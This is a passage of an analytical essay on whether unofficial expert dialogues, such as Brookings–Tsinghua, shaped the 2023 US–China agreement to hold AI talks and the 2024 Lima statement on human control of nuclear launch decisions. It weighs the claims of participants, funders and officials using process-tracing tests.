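# Did unofficial dialogue shape the 2024 US–China AI talks and the statement on human control of nuclear weapons?

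## The agreements of 2023 and 2024, and how influence on them can be tested

In November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China held the first of these talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

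By then, experts and former officials from both countries had spent years discussing AI and international security in private meetings that bound neither government. One series, run by the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, began in 2019. Some people say these meetings made the later government agreements easier to reach. Others credit official diplomacy, or think the two governments followed their own interests when the timing suited them. How well each explanation holds up depends largely on which agreement is being explained and how strictly one defines "influence".

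### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate, south of San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives AI one sentence, which says the leaders agreed that their governments should talk about the dangers of advanced AI and about making it safer. It does not connect AI with nuclear weapons. A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting, and the other side need not have agreed to it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave the decision its own headline, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the AI talks a "modest deliverable". Neither government had explained what form the talks would take or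 what they would cover, and China's official statement only listed AI beside subjects such as counternarcotics.

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) presented it as the follow-up to Woodside and reported an exchange of views on AI risk but no agreement. Each government published its own summary, and PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* shows that both sides brought complaints as well as ideas.

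Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters afterwards that the affirmation about nuclear weapons was the first the United States and China had made together (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) made a slightly stronger claim about China alone, that it had never made such a statement before. If that is right, the main question about Lima is why Beijing was willing to make the statement.

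The promise to hold talks, the day of talks and the sentence about nuclear weapons each need a separate explanation. Even if outside experts helped to bring AI before the two presidents in 2023, that would not show that they influenced the nuclear sentence of 2024. Sullivan said that the governments "did not have this agreement at Woodside", so at least part of what produced it must have happened in the year between the summits.

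### What the Lima sentence covers

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." China's foreign ministry published two accounts. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same English wording for this clause, except that the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. It also lacks the American readout's lines on the risks and safety of AI systems and on developing military AI with prudence.

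About three and a half hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a spokesperson's fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both missing lines and the verb "affirmed". The omission from the shorter version is therefore weak evidence that Beijing cared less about military AI than Washington did. The close agreement of the nuclear clause in all three texts is more telling. Two governments that summarise a conversation independently do not usually choose the same dozen words, so officials had very probably settled the wording beforehand.

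The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and Sullivan explained it to reporters as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, makes the connection explicit by saying the presidents want human control "instead of AI", a phrase that neither government used in its readout. Taken literally, the official wording would rule out any automatic launch mechanism, including one without AI.

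The Lima statement is also narrower than it may sound. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and transmit their orders. The presidents required a person to take part (a "human in the loop") only in the decision to use the weapons. They left out the sensors and software used to detect incoming missiles, the choice of targets, and the transmission of the order to the forces. A president with a few minutes to act could trust a warning produced by one machine and pick from a list of options drawn up by another without breaking the statement, because a human would still have made the decision.

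The two governments also did not say what "control" requires or offer any way to verify each other's conduct. Sullivan acknowledged these limits, saying that one has to start with "basic principles" and build from there. He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He also distinguished nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He placed the Lima statement in the first category and would not predict further steps.

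Because the Lima commitment is short and general, it is easy to agree to, but its origin is hard to explain. A long technical agreement might contain an unusual definition or procedure that a historian could trace to its inventor, but the Lima sentence contains neither.

### Talks that governments can disown

Diplomats sort talks between rival countries into tracks. In Track I, the official track, government representatives negotiate, and what they say counts as their government's position. Track II is unofficial dialogue between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the outside experts but attend in a personal capacity. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) traces the term "track two diplomacy" to a 1981 article by William Davidson and Joseph Montville, who had in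 mind private meetings where people from both sides could talk "with minimal risk and without prior commitments".

That phrase largely explains why governments tolerate such meetings and sometimes welcome them. Suppose an American diplomat formally proposes that both countries renounce some use of AI. Both governments then have to deal with the consequences if China refuses, and even a cautious expression of interest reveals something about China's position. If an American professor makes the same proposal to a Chinese professor, the Chinese professor can sound out people at home and report their reaction. If either government dislikes where the discussion is going, it can drop the idea without having officially proposed or refused anything. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) report in *Oslo and Its Aftermath* that advocates of Track II emphasize this use. Unofficial participants can try out proposals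 before formal diplomacy begins, and they can keep in contact when official diplomacy has become impossible. Their examples include the Pugwash meetings, at which Soviet and American scientists and military analysts discussed steps towards cooperation on nuclear issues during the Cold War.

The same deniability limits what the talks can achieve. A Chinese expert's "yes" does not commit Beijing. American participants have to guess whether he is passing on his government's view, anticipating it, or just being agreeable, and officials in Washington then have to judge whether that guess is right. Track 1.5 talks remove one of these steps because an official hears the answer in person, but the answer is still not binding.

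### Four strengths of influence

Researchers use the word "transfer" for the passage of ideas, wording or confidence from unofficial talks into government decisions. Paffenholz and Hashem suggest asking what people transfer, to whom, and how. They collected 36 possible routes, from fairly passive ones, such as sending the negotiators a paper, through joint meetings, to the most direct, in which a participant in the unofficial talks advises the negotiators or joins the official talks. They studied the wars in Yemen and Syria, where a United Nations mediator could receive such papers. Washington and Beijing had no mediator, so an idea from the unofficial talks had to reach officials in one capital or the other, and both governments had to accept it before it could appear in a joint statement.

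"Influence" can mean at least four things here, and they differ in how much they claim.

The weakest form of influence is agenda-setting. Experts keep raising a subject until officials take it up, and the officials may then do whatever they like with it. The claim about Woodside naturally takes this form, since it has to explain why AI was among the summit's subjects.

Unofficial talks may also give officials who already want an agreement a sentence that both sides can accept. Borrowed wording is an obvious thing to look for in the Lima statement, but "human control" is an ordinary English phrase, and two groups worried about the same danger could choose it independently.

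A third possibility is that the unofficial talks give officials confidence that the other side would agree. Leaders do not like to have a proposal turned down at a summit. If American experts reported that their Chinese counterparts had no difficulty with the principle, American officials might have thought it worth raising. Such confidence could have mattered for all three outcomes. It is also the form of influence least likely to leave a written record, because it can change what officials expect without changing what they write.

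The strongest claim is that the unofficial dialogue changed what the governments decided, and that without it the official AI talks or the statement on nuclear weapons would not have happened, or at least not when they did. People tend to understand the claim this way when someone says that unofficial dialogue "led to" an agreement. None of the weaker claims implies it, because experts can draft the wording of a statement that the two governments would have made anyway in slightly different words.

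Research on other conflicts gives some reason to expect the weaker forms of influence more often than the strongest. Çuhadar and Dayton studied 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004, and interviewed many of the organisers. They note that several earlier researchers on the same conflict found transfer to the official negotiations, but that it mostly contributed to the negotiating process rather than the outcome. One of those earlier works, *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Cuhadar 2009), compares four projects on water and Jerusalem. Çuhadar and Dayton judged in 2012 that nobody had yet validated practitioners' beliefs about the conditions under which transfer works.

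The Oslo process is a famous exception. It began with unofficial meetings, sponsored by Norway, between Israeli academics and people close to the Palestine Liberation Organization, and ended in the official accord of 1993. The unofficial talks turned into the official ones, so the connection is easy to see. Evidence is needed to establish whether anything comparable happened between the United States and China. Their embassies and diplomats were in regular contact, so they had much less need of outsiders to carry a message.

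### How to test the claim

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event without a large sample of similar events to compare it with. One method is process tracing, in which the researcher works out what evidence each rival explanation should have left if it were true, then looks for that evidence. Mahoney, writing in *Sociological Methods and Research*, separates three tasks: establishing that the earlier event happened, that the later event happened, and that the first caused the second. For the unofficial talks and the Lima statement, the first two tasks are easy, and all the difficulty lies in establishing that the talks caused the statement.

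Some evidence of influence is stronger than other evidence. A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. For example, if the experts never discussed nuclear weapons before November 2024, they did not supply the sentence on nuclear weapons. Passing proves little, however, since many false explanations would pass too. An explanation that passes a *smoking-gun test* is very nearly proved, but one that fails may still be true, because influence often leaves no written record. Much more common are clues that make an explanation somewhat more or less likely without settling the question. The political scientist Andrew Bennett cautions in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) that even a smoking gun does not exclude other explanations. An official memo that copied its wording from an expert paper would be strong evidence of transfer, but the governments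 might still have agreed to the wording because it suited their interests.

Applied to the four strengths of influence, the tests look roughly like this.

| What the unofficial talks may have done | What must be true for the claim to survive | What would nearly prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Put a subject on the agenda | Experts raised it with people close to government before officials took it up | An official's memo from the time that proposes the subject and names the talks as its source |
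| Supplied wording | The wording, or something close to it, appears in an unofficial text that officials could have seen before they drafted their own | An official draft that repeats an odd phrase or a mistake from that text |
| Gave officials confidence | Officials learned from the talks, before they acted, how the other side was likely to answer | An official's account, from the time, of relying on that report |
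| Changed a decision | At least one government was undecided or unwilling when the talks reached it | Records of officials changing course because of what they had heard from the talks |

Dates alone do not satisfy any of these tests. Experts were meeting in 2019 and the presidents reached their agreements in 2023 and 2024, but one would expect the same order if both groups were responding to advances in AI, because experts can arrange meetings faster than presidents can. The influence may even have run in the opposite direction. A government that intends to raise a subject officially can encourage its experts to try it out first, and their discussion will then come earlier even though the official intention caused it. The claim that unofficial talks shaped the agreements requires that the talks came first, but the fact that they did is only weak evidence for it.

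The rival explanations also need testing. If official diplomacy produced the Lima sentence, officials should have held the position themselves and used their own channels to press the other side to accept it. If interest and timing explain it, the agreement should coincide with a change in what the two governments stood to gain, whatever the experts were doing. More than one explanation can be true, since experts might suggest an idea that diplomats then negotiate and leaders accept because they give up little by doing so. The dispute would then be about how much the experts added, and the useful evidence is evidence that would look different if they had not taken part.

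### Who would know, and who would tell

The people in the best position to answer have reasons not to be candid. Track II participants talk freely because the meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see the records that would help most. Participants and their institutes also depend on funders who want results, and an agreement between two presidents is about as good a result as they could report. An expert who says the talks "paved the way" may be sincere, but the statement is weak evidence that they did.

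Many practitioners are pessimistic about their own effect. Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed 31 people who had taken part in, organised or funded talks on Yemen and Syria, including some on the official side, and heard few detailed examples of success. One interviewee, after describing how many versions an idea goes through, asked "how, at the end, could you say that this happened because of track two". Another said that organisers cannot measure what reaches the official discussions because they do not sit in them. But the same interviewee said their organisation had traced its impact by monitoring how much the UN envoy referred to its initiatives in his briefings to the Security Council. This method is sensible where officials are willing to name their sources in public, but officials who negotiate about nuclear weapons seldom have much reason to do so. De Vries and Maoz remark in *Tracking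 for peace* that scholars have rarely examined how unofficial meetings affect political reality, and their own study relies on participants' experiences.

Officials, by contrast, have reasons to understate outside influence. They may want the credit for their own government, keep a channel private to protect it, or avoid embarrassing the other side by describing how it changed its position. At the Lima briefing, a reporter said that China had refused only weeks or months before to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul on AI and nuclear launches, and asked how Beijing's stance had changed. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making. Asked whether the Chinese position had moved in negotiation, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps". His answer is compatible with every explanation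 proposed, so his failure to mention outside experts is not evidence that they did nothing.

Testimony deserves more weight when an official credits outsiders or an expert plays down his own part, because each is giving up credit he could have kept. A paper from before November 2024 is better evidence than a recollection from after it, when everybody knew which ideas had been adopted. Most testimony of this kind is still likely to come from the American side. China's foreign ministry does not explain how the nuclear clause came about in either of its accounts of Lima. If Beijing had to be persuaded, evidence from the Chinese side would be the most useful, and there is the least of it.

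## The case that unofficial talks prepared the ground

People who credit the unofficial talks give roughly this account. Around 2018 and 2019, when Washington and Beijing had little trust in each other and hardly talked about AI, small groups of American and Chinese experts began meeting privately to work out what could go wrong if both militaries adopted it. They agreed on some points, and officials heard about it. By November 2023, the officials preparing the Woodside summit knew that AI was a subject they could safely put before their presidents. A year later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle one of the expert groups had already agreed on.

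Most of the people who say unofficial talks prepared the ground took part in those talks or funded them. The experts met in several separate channels with different members and subjects, so evidence that one channel mattered does little to show whether the others did.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best documented channel is between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, described how the dialogue began at a public webinar in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted an international forum with a special session on AI governance. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold their own dialogue on AI and national security.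 The first round took place that October. The South China Morning Post reported after the third round that Fu led the Chinese side and that John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the American side. Fu told an audience at Tsinghua that experts thought the weaponisation of AI was inevitable and so wanted to find a way to govern it.

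Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, gave two reasons for it in the webinar. In 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go years before most people expected. He and his colleagues feared that each country would build up military AI without knowing what the other intended, and that a misunderstanding could lead to a conflict neither wanted. The second reason was the history of nuclear weapons. Meserole said useful nuclear rules had emerged first between two superpowers and later spread to other countries, so it made sense to begin with the two countries that were investing most in AI.

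The talks were funded by the Berggruen Institute, a research institute in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of one of Australia's richest people, Andrew Forrest. The teams met about twice a year in third countries, or by video during the pandemic. They held their ninth round in Munich on 18 February 2024 and had completed eleven by January 2025.

At first the two sides published nothing. Before the early rounds, they exchanged memos on how each understood the subject, and Meserole thought the most valuable ones dealt with the ways AI systems fail. He reasoned that if American planners believe the Chinese do not understand these failures and will field unsafe systems anyway, they can argue for rushing American systems into service before those systems are ready, and Chinese planners can argue the same about the Americans. A memo in which the other side describes the same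 failures weakens that argument in both countries.

The teams then turned to hypothetical scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, wrote some in which something went wrong by accident and the reader could not tell whether China or the United States was at fault. Chinese members wrote others. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Schneider recalled that the first set of scenarios included one about AI and nuclear use, and that participants were more willing to discuss it than she had expected, but she did not give a date. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who played in these games, remembered that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

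The teams spent much of the remaining time on language. A working group began a glossary of AI terms, encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of discussion. The teams set out and compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to write a single definition for each term. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS who joined the group in 2023, said that when they discussed "meaningful human control", they wanted to find out why the two sides understood the phrase differently as well as whether they could agree on it. The glossary appeared in August 2024 according to Colin Kahl, who by then led the American delegation, and in September according to the Minderoo Foundation.

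The important document for the argument about influence is an earlier one, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published in April 2024. In it, Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, summarized what the two teams had agreed. Both teams thought that weapons using AI should comply with international law, especially the rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and on proportionate force, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They had also reached a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

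Hass and Kahl published this seven months before Lima, so at least one group of experts had agreed on the principle in advance. The claim about Lima therefore passes its hoop test. Hass and Kahl do not say in which round the teams reached this understanding, or how much argument it took.

Three weeks later, the Chinese organisers published their own history of the project, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), which confirms much of the American account. It says the scenarios by then covered autonomous weapons, the deep ocean, space and the use of large language models to support decisions in battle. It also says the teams had reached consensus on 25 terms but still disagreed about the difference between autonomy and intelligence. The article does not mention nuclear weapons. It comes closest when it says that experts on both sides stressed the role of humans in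 managing crises, and when it refers, several times, to "strategic stability", which usually means a situation in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first.

This is not a contradiction. Xiao and Zhu describe military AI as a sensitive subject for the two governments, and they may have thought that Chinese scholars should not announce an understanding about nuclear use before their government had a public position on it. Still, the American organisers are the source for the common understanding that matters most for the Lima statement. Xiao and Zhu are also less upbeat in general, writing that the discussions "progressed haltingly" as relations between the two countries worsened.

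### The talks in Thailand

In May 2024, while the two governments met in Geneva, another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand for unofficial talks. These talks were part of a series that took up AI in about 2018, when one participant proposed the subject. The Americans in Thailand included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Before the meeting, he and an anonymous former senior American official were interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Both had joined the series after leaving government.

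According to the former official, the Chinese members wanted to begin with general principles, and the Americans moved the discussion to particular cases. In one case, an invented country's weapon hits another country's aircraft and kills the pilot. The country that owns the weapon says the strike was unintended and the algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the one between China and the United States. To be believed, the owner would need to have already done a great deal of work on safety standards and made the system open enough for outsiders to see what had gone wrong. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". This is an American's account of how Americans persuaded their Chinese counterparts, and a Chinese participant might describe it differently.

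By the time Shanahan joined, around 2020, the group had moved on to drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons. He found that the two sides meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapon" and noticed how far apart they were only after both had put their definitions in writing. The group next discussed test and evaluation, the procedures a military uses to check that a weapon works as it should. It also wanted standards for investigating accidents, because neither country would let the other's investigators in, and each would want to know that a faulty weapon had been withdrawn until it was repaired. The mood was sometimes unfriendly. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked whether that meant one dead American. The American who told the story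 thought the official might have been joking.

DefenseScoop does not name the organisation that convened these talks, but two documents appear to have come out of them. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva, has published a draft code of conduct for military systems using AI, which it attributes to two years of consultations it convened among Chinese, American and other experts. In December 2024 a group with a similar membership finished a paper on testing. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary of that paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 22 recommended practices, one of which calls for standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", much as the former official had described in May. The resemblance makes a connection likely, but neither organisation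 mentions Thailand, so the convener is still unconfirmed.

The series does little to explain the Lima statement, whoever organised it. Shanahan named nuclear command and control as one reason why unofficial dialogue was worthwhile. But the test-and-evaluation paper, if it does come from this series, mentions the subject only in a recommendation that testers look for catastrophic errors, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems". None of its 22 practices covers who should decide on nuclear use, and the group finished the paper after Lima.

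### AI companies in Geneva

Two further meetings, held in Geneva in July and October 2023, brought in companies that build AI models. Scientists and policy experts from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and other outlets relayed its report, including Il Sole 24 Ore in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), which also draws on the Financial Times. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024) also names the group and reports that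 the participants shared a worry about misinformation and its effects on society.

Unlike the military dialogues, these meetings covered the risks of AI in general and the need to invest in safety research. One source thought that international standards on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) were impossible unless these particular organisations agreed, and that other parties would follow more easily if they did. The group planned further meetings on technical proposals.

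An unnamed negotiator said that the organisers had briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China before the meetings. Supporters of the unofficial talks can take this as a sign that the US and Chinese governments were listening in the months before Woodside. It could equally mean that the governments were already interested in AI risk and were glad to see the companies explore it. Because the briefings came first, they cannot have included anything the experts learned at the meetings.

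By late 2024, dialogues with other purposes had also begun to include AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) reports that former officials and experts met in Washington on 7 and 8 October 2024, less than six weeks before Lima, for the seventh round of a series on the digital economy. Their programme covered AI, semiconductors, electric vehicles and cross-border data transfers. The people who claim influence on the three government outcomes do not cite that meeting, but it is a sign of how ordinary the subject had become. Private discussions of AI between Americans and Chinese were unusual in 2019, but five years later an official in either capital could have learned what the other side thought from several groups, as well as from the official talks.

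### How an idea would travel from experts to presidents

The participants describe much the same route from their meetings to a government decision. Experts first look for something that both sides can accept. Scenarios help by drawing attention to accidents, which neither country wants, rather than to competition, where each country wants the other to lose. The experts do not need a complete agreement, only one point that both governments could accept.

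The second step is to tell people in government. The participant who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop said that former officials like himself and Shanahan could talk to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". Xiao and Zhu describe how CISS and Brookings did this more formally, through reports to government departments. Such conversations mostly give a serving American official some confidence that the Chinese will not refuse to discuss the subject, resent its being raised or use it to demand something else.

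Someone in government then has to act on the information. According to the anonymous participant, AI was so complicated that outsiders had to "set the table" and make officials on both sides comfortable enough to "push up to their leaders" a recommendation to discuss it. R. David Edelman, a member of the Brookings delegation who has also worked in government, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that serving officials do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, so they depend on outsiders to explore where agreement might be possible.

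Xiao made the same point from a Chinese perspective at the Brookings webinar. She said the governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly, so academics and think tanks should go ahead with the research the governments would need later.

All of this is plausible, but it depends on participants briefing officials in both capitals. An American can brief his former colleagues, but he can only hope, as the anonymous participant put it, that "the same thing happens on the Chinese side". That participant had some grounds for hope, because he assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. He did not mind, since a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster. His attitude was sensible, but it also shows how little the Americans knew about what happened to their ideas in China.

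This route makes most sense when officials find a topic unfamiliar and do not know how the other side will react, which describes AI before the Woodside summit quite well. It is less obviously needed for a principle as simple as human control over nuclear weapons. The experts had nothing difficult to explain about that principle, and the only useful thing they could have told officials was that Beijing would agree to it.

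### Woodside and the official talks

The same anonymous participant makes the boldest claim about Woodside. He told DefenseScoop that one could say "with some degree of confidence" that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven deliverables without Track II dialogues. He is claiming, with two hedges, that the talks changed a decision, which is the strongest of the four kinds of influence. He does not say which official heard what, or when. He speaks of Track II dialogues in the plural, so he may mean his own series, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, or all of them.

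It is hard to know how much weight to give him. He spoke in May 2024, before there was a Lima statement to take credit for, and he gained no public reputation from the remark because he made it anonymously. His series did benefit, as its members then wanted governments to adopt their testing standards. He was also no longer in government by the time of the summit, so his account of why officials recommended the subject is at best second-hand.

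Another difficulty is that the official talks and his series covered different subjects. The official talks were about the risks of advanced AI, while the Thailand series and most of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue dealt with weapons. The unofficial talks closest to what the presidents agreed to discuss were the company meetings of July and October 2023, the second held only weeks before the summit. Yet Salman Shaikh, whose organisation arranged those meetings, described their purpose modestly to the Financial Times, as underscoring the risks and opportunities of AI models in wide use, and did not mention the summit. The weapons experts might still have helped by making AI in general seem a subject the two countries could discuss, which is roughly what the anonymous participant says. But if their own agenda had carried much weight with governments, the Woodside announcement would probably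 have included military AI.

Hass and Kahl claim less about the official talks that followed. In the April 2024 Brookings article, they write that both sides intended their discretion "in part to help lay a path" for the governments to gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. The next sentence reports that the presidents had endorsed an official dialogue on AI. Hass and Kahl do not say that the unofficial work led to this endorsement, though a reader could easily infer it from the order of the sentences. Both men had a stake in how people saw the project. Kahl led the American delegation, and the article argues that the unofficial dialogue should continue alongside the official one and that the two should inform each other.

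Later writers dropped the qualification and presented an intention as an accomplished fact, apparently without any new evidence. An article on China-US Focus, a website that publishes Chinese and American commentary, says that Track II channels had laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, written in 2026, says the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped to lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting.

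Hass himself has since weakened the claim that unofficial talks prepared the ground. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, he called the Biden administration's one attempt at an official AI dialogue "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. His criticism carries more weight because he helps to run the dialogue that was supposed to have prepared the way, and so had reason to be kinder. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Unofficial contacts might have persuaded officials that a meeting was possible while doing nothing to settle its agenda, which is a job for diplomats. But that would give the experts a much smaller share in what happened in Geneva.

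### Lima

People connected with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began linking it to the Lima statement soon after the statement appeared. Kahl did so most carefully. Opening the January 2025 webinar at Brookings, he said that the participants had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed this principle in Lima. Saying that the presidents endorsed it suggests that the principle already existed, but Kahl did not say that they got it from the dialogue. As a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, he was better placed than most experts to know how the American government makes such decisions.

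Forrest, whose foundation had paid for much of the work, spoke next and went further. In the automated transcript, which is full of errors, he seems to say that the progress on human control of nuclear weapons came from the publication of the common glossary. This is hard to accept, because the first six terms the teams discussed were about autonomy, lethality and types of weapon, and the glossary compares definitions without resolving their differences. At most, it could have helped officials understand what the other side meant by its terms, but the Lima statement doesn't define the terms it uses.

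He was clearer in Caporn's Australian newspaper article, *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use*, which quotes him as saying that the forum's work "underpinned the agreement" between the presidents. Caporn goes further and writes that the talks resulted in the agreement. In an account of what the dialogue had achieved, the Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle* presents the Lima statement as "another pivotal agreement" directly after the glossary, leaving readers to infer that the dialogue contributed to it.

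Brookings makes the claim most firmly in *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary written after the summit. It says the groundwork for the presidents' decision "was laid over five years of discussions" in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but gives no evidence for this. After that one sentence about the dialogue, the commentary discusses the Cuban missile crisis and two nuclear scares of 1983, and argues that a machine trained on the military doctrine of the time might have started a war where people held back. That is a good argument for the principle of human control, but it has no bearing on where the presidents got the principle.

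The funder and the newspaper therefore make stronger claims than Kahl did, on the same evidence. That evidence consists of the experts' common understanding, which Hass and Kahl had reported before the summit, and the presidents' statement, which expresses the same principle. Brookings and Minderoo both benefit if people believe that the understanding produced the statement. A few sentences after mentioning Lima, Kahl thanked Minderoo and said that the dialogue would not be possible without its support. The Berggruen Institute, the dialogue's other funder, appears to have made no similar claim.

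CISS has been more restrained. At the webinar, Xiao said she personally believed the dialogue had met its original objectives of opening a channel of communication and building understanding and trust among the experts. She added that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and limited, and she did not mention Lima. In June 2026 the center published a collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which her colleague Sun Chenghao praises the Lima statement as an important consensus and a "clear red line". He does not credit Track II for the statement, although he recommends such talks as a way to build agreement among experts that can eventually support official talks.

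Chinese scholars may have good reasons to keep quiet about a real success. An institute in Beijing has little to gain by suggesting that Xi Jinping adopted an idea from private discussions with Americans, and it could lose a good deal. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence against the claim. But it also means that no Chinese source confirms that word of the experts' agreement reached Beijing and made a difference there.

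Xiao and Zhu's expectations before Lima are more useful evidence, because they wrote them down in April 2024 without knowing what would happen. They thought that official talks might well take up the governance of AI in general and that communication on military AI was unlikely for the time being. If five years of dialogue had shown that Beijing was ready to make a statement about AI and nuclear weapons, the Chinese organisers should have been among the first to know, but nothing in their forecast suggests that they did. But Xiao and Zhu had something larger in mind than a single sentence in a summit statement, and they named the American election and the uncertainty of American policy towards China as obstacles, without mentioning any reluctance in Beijing.

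## The case that official diplomacy produced the result

The American officials who dealt with China describe the Lima statement as their own work. By their account, the United States adopted the principle of human control for its own nuclear forces in 2022, Britain and France made the same commitment, and American officials then spent about two years asking China for a similar commitment. Xi agreed at his last meeting with Biden. Experts were holding unofficial meetings during this period, but the American government already had the idea and its own channels for proposing it to Beijing.

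The officials have better evidence about the American side than the experts do, because much of what they describe happened in public. Most of that evidence concerns Lima, and officials have explained less about how AI reached the Woodside agenda.

### How human control became American policy

The idea of restricting the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons reached the White House from a government commission. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States do this in its 2021 final report. Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the transcript of a 2026 podcast, he recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the government announce it would not use AI for such decisions. Defense Department officials found the suggestion "weird" and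 wondered why anyone would want to use AI that way. By McGuire's account, the promise became official policy almost because they had more important issues to argue about.

McGuire claims some credit for himself, but the rest of the story hardly flatters the government, which makes it easier to believe. The story also includes a named person who carried an idea from the group that recommended it into an office that could act on it, which the case for Track II lacks.

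The policy document was the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at Biden's National Security Council, says on the same podcast that this commitment appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation, including accidental nuclear use. He believes it was the first official policy of its kind among the five recognised nuclear powers.

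Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment the same year and submitted a joint document with the United States to the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, describe the Lima statement as an echo of that document. The principle is the same, but the two presidents promised less than the three allies, whose commitment also covered the actions that inform a decision. Vaddi calls the sentence that China accepted "much simpler, less expansive".

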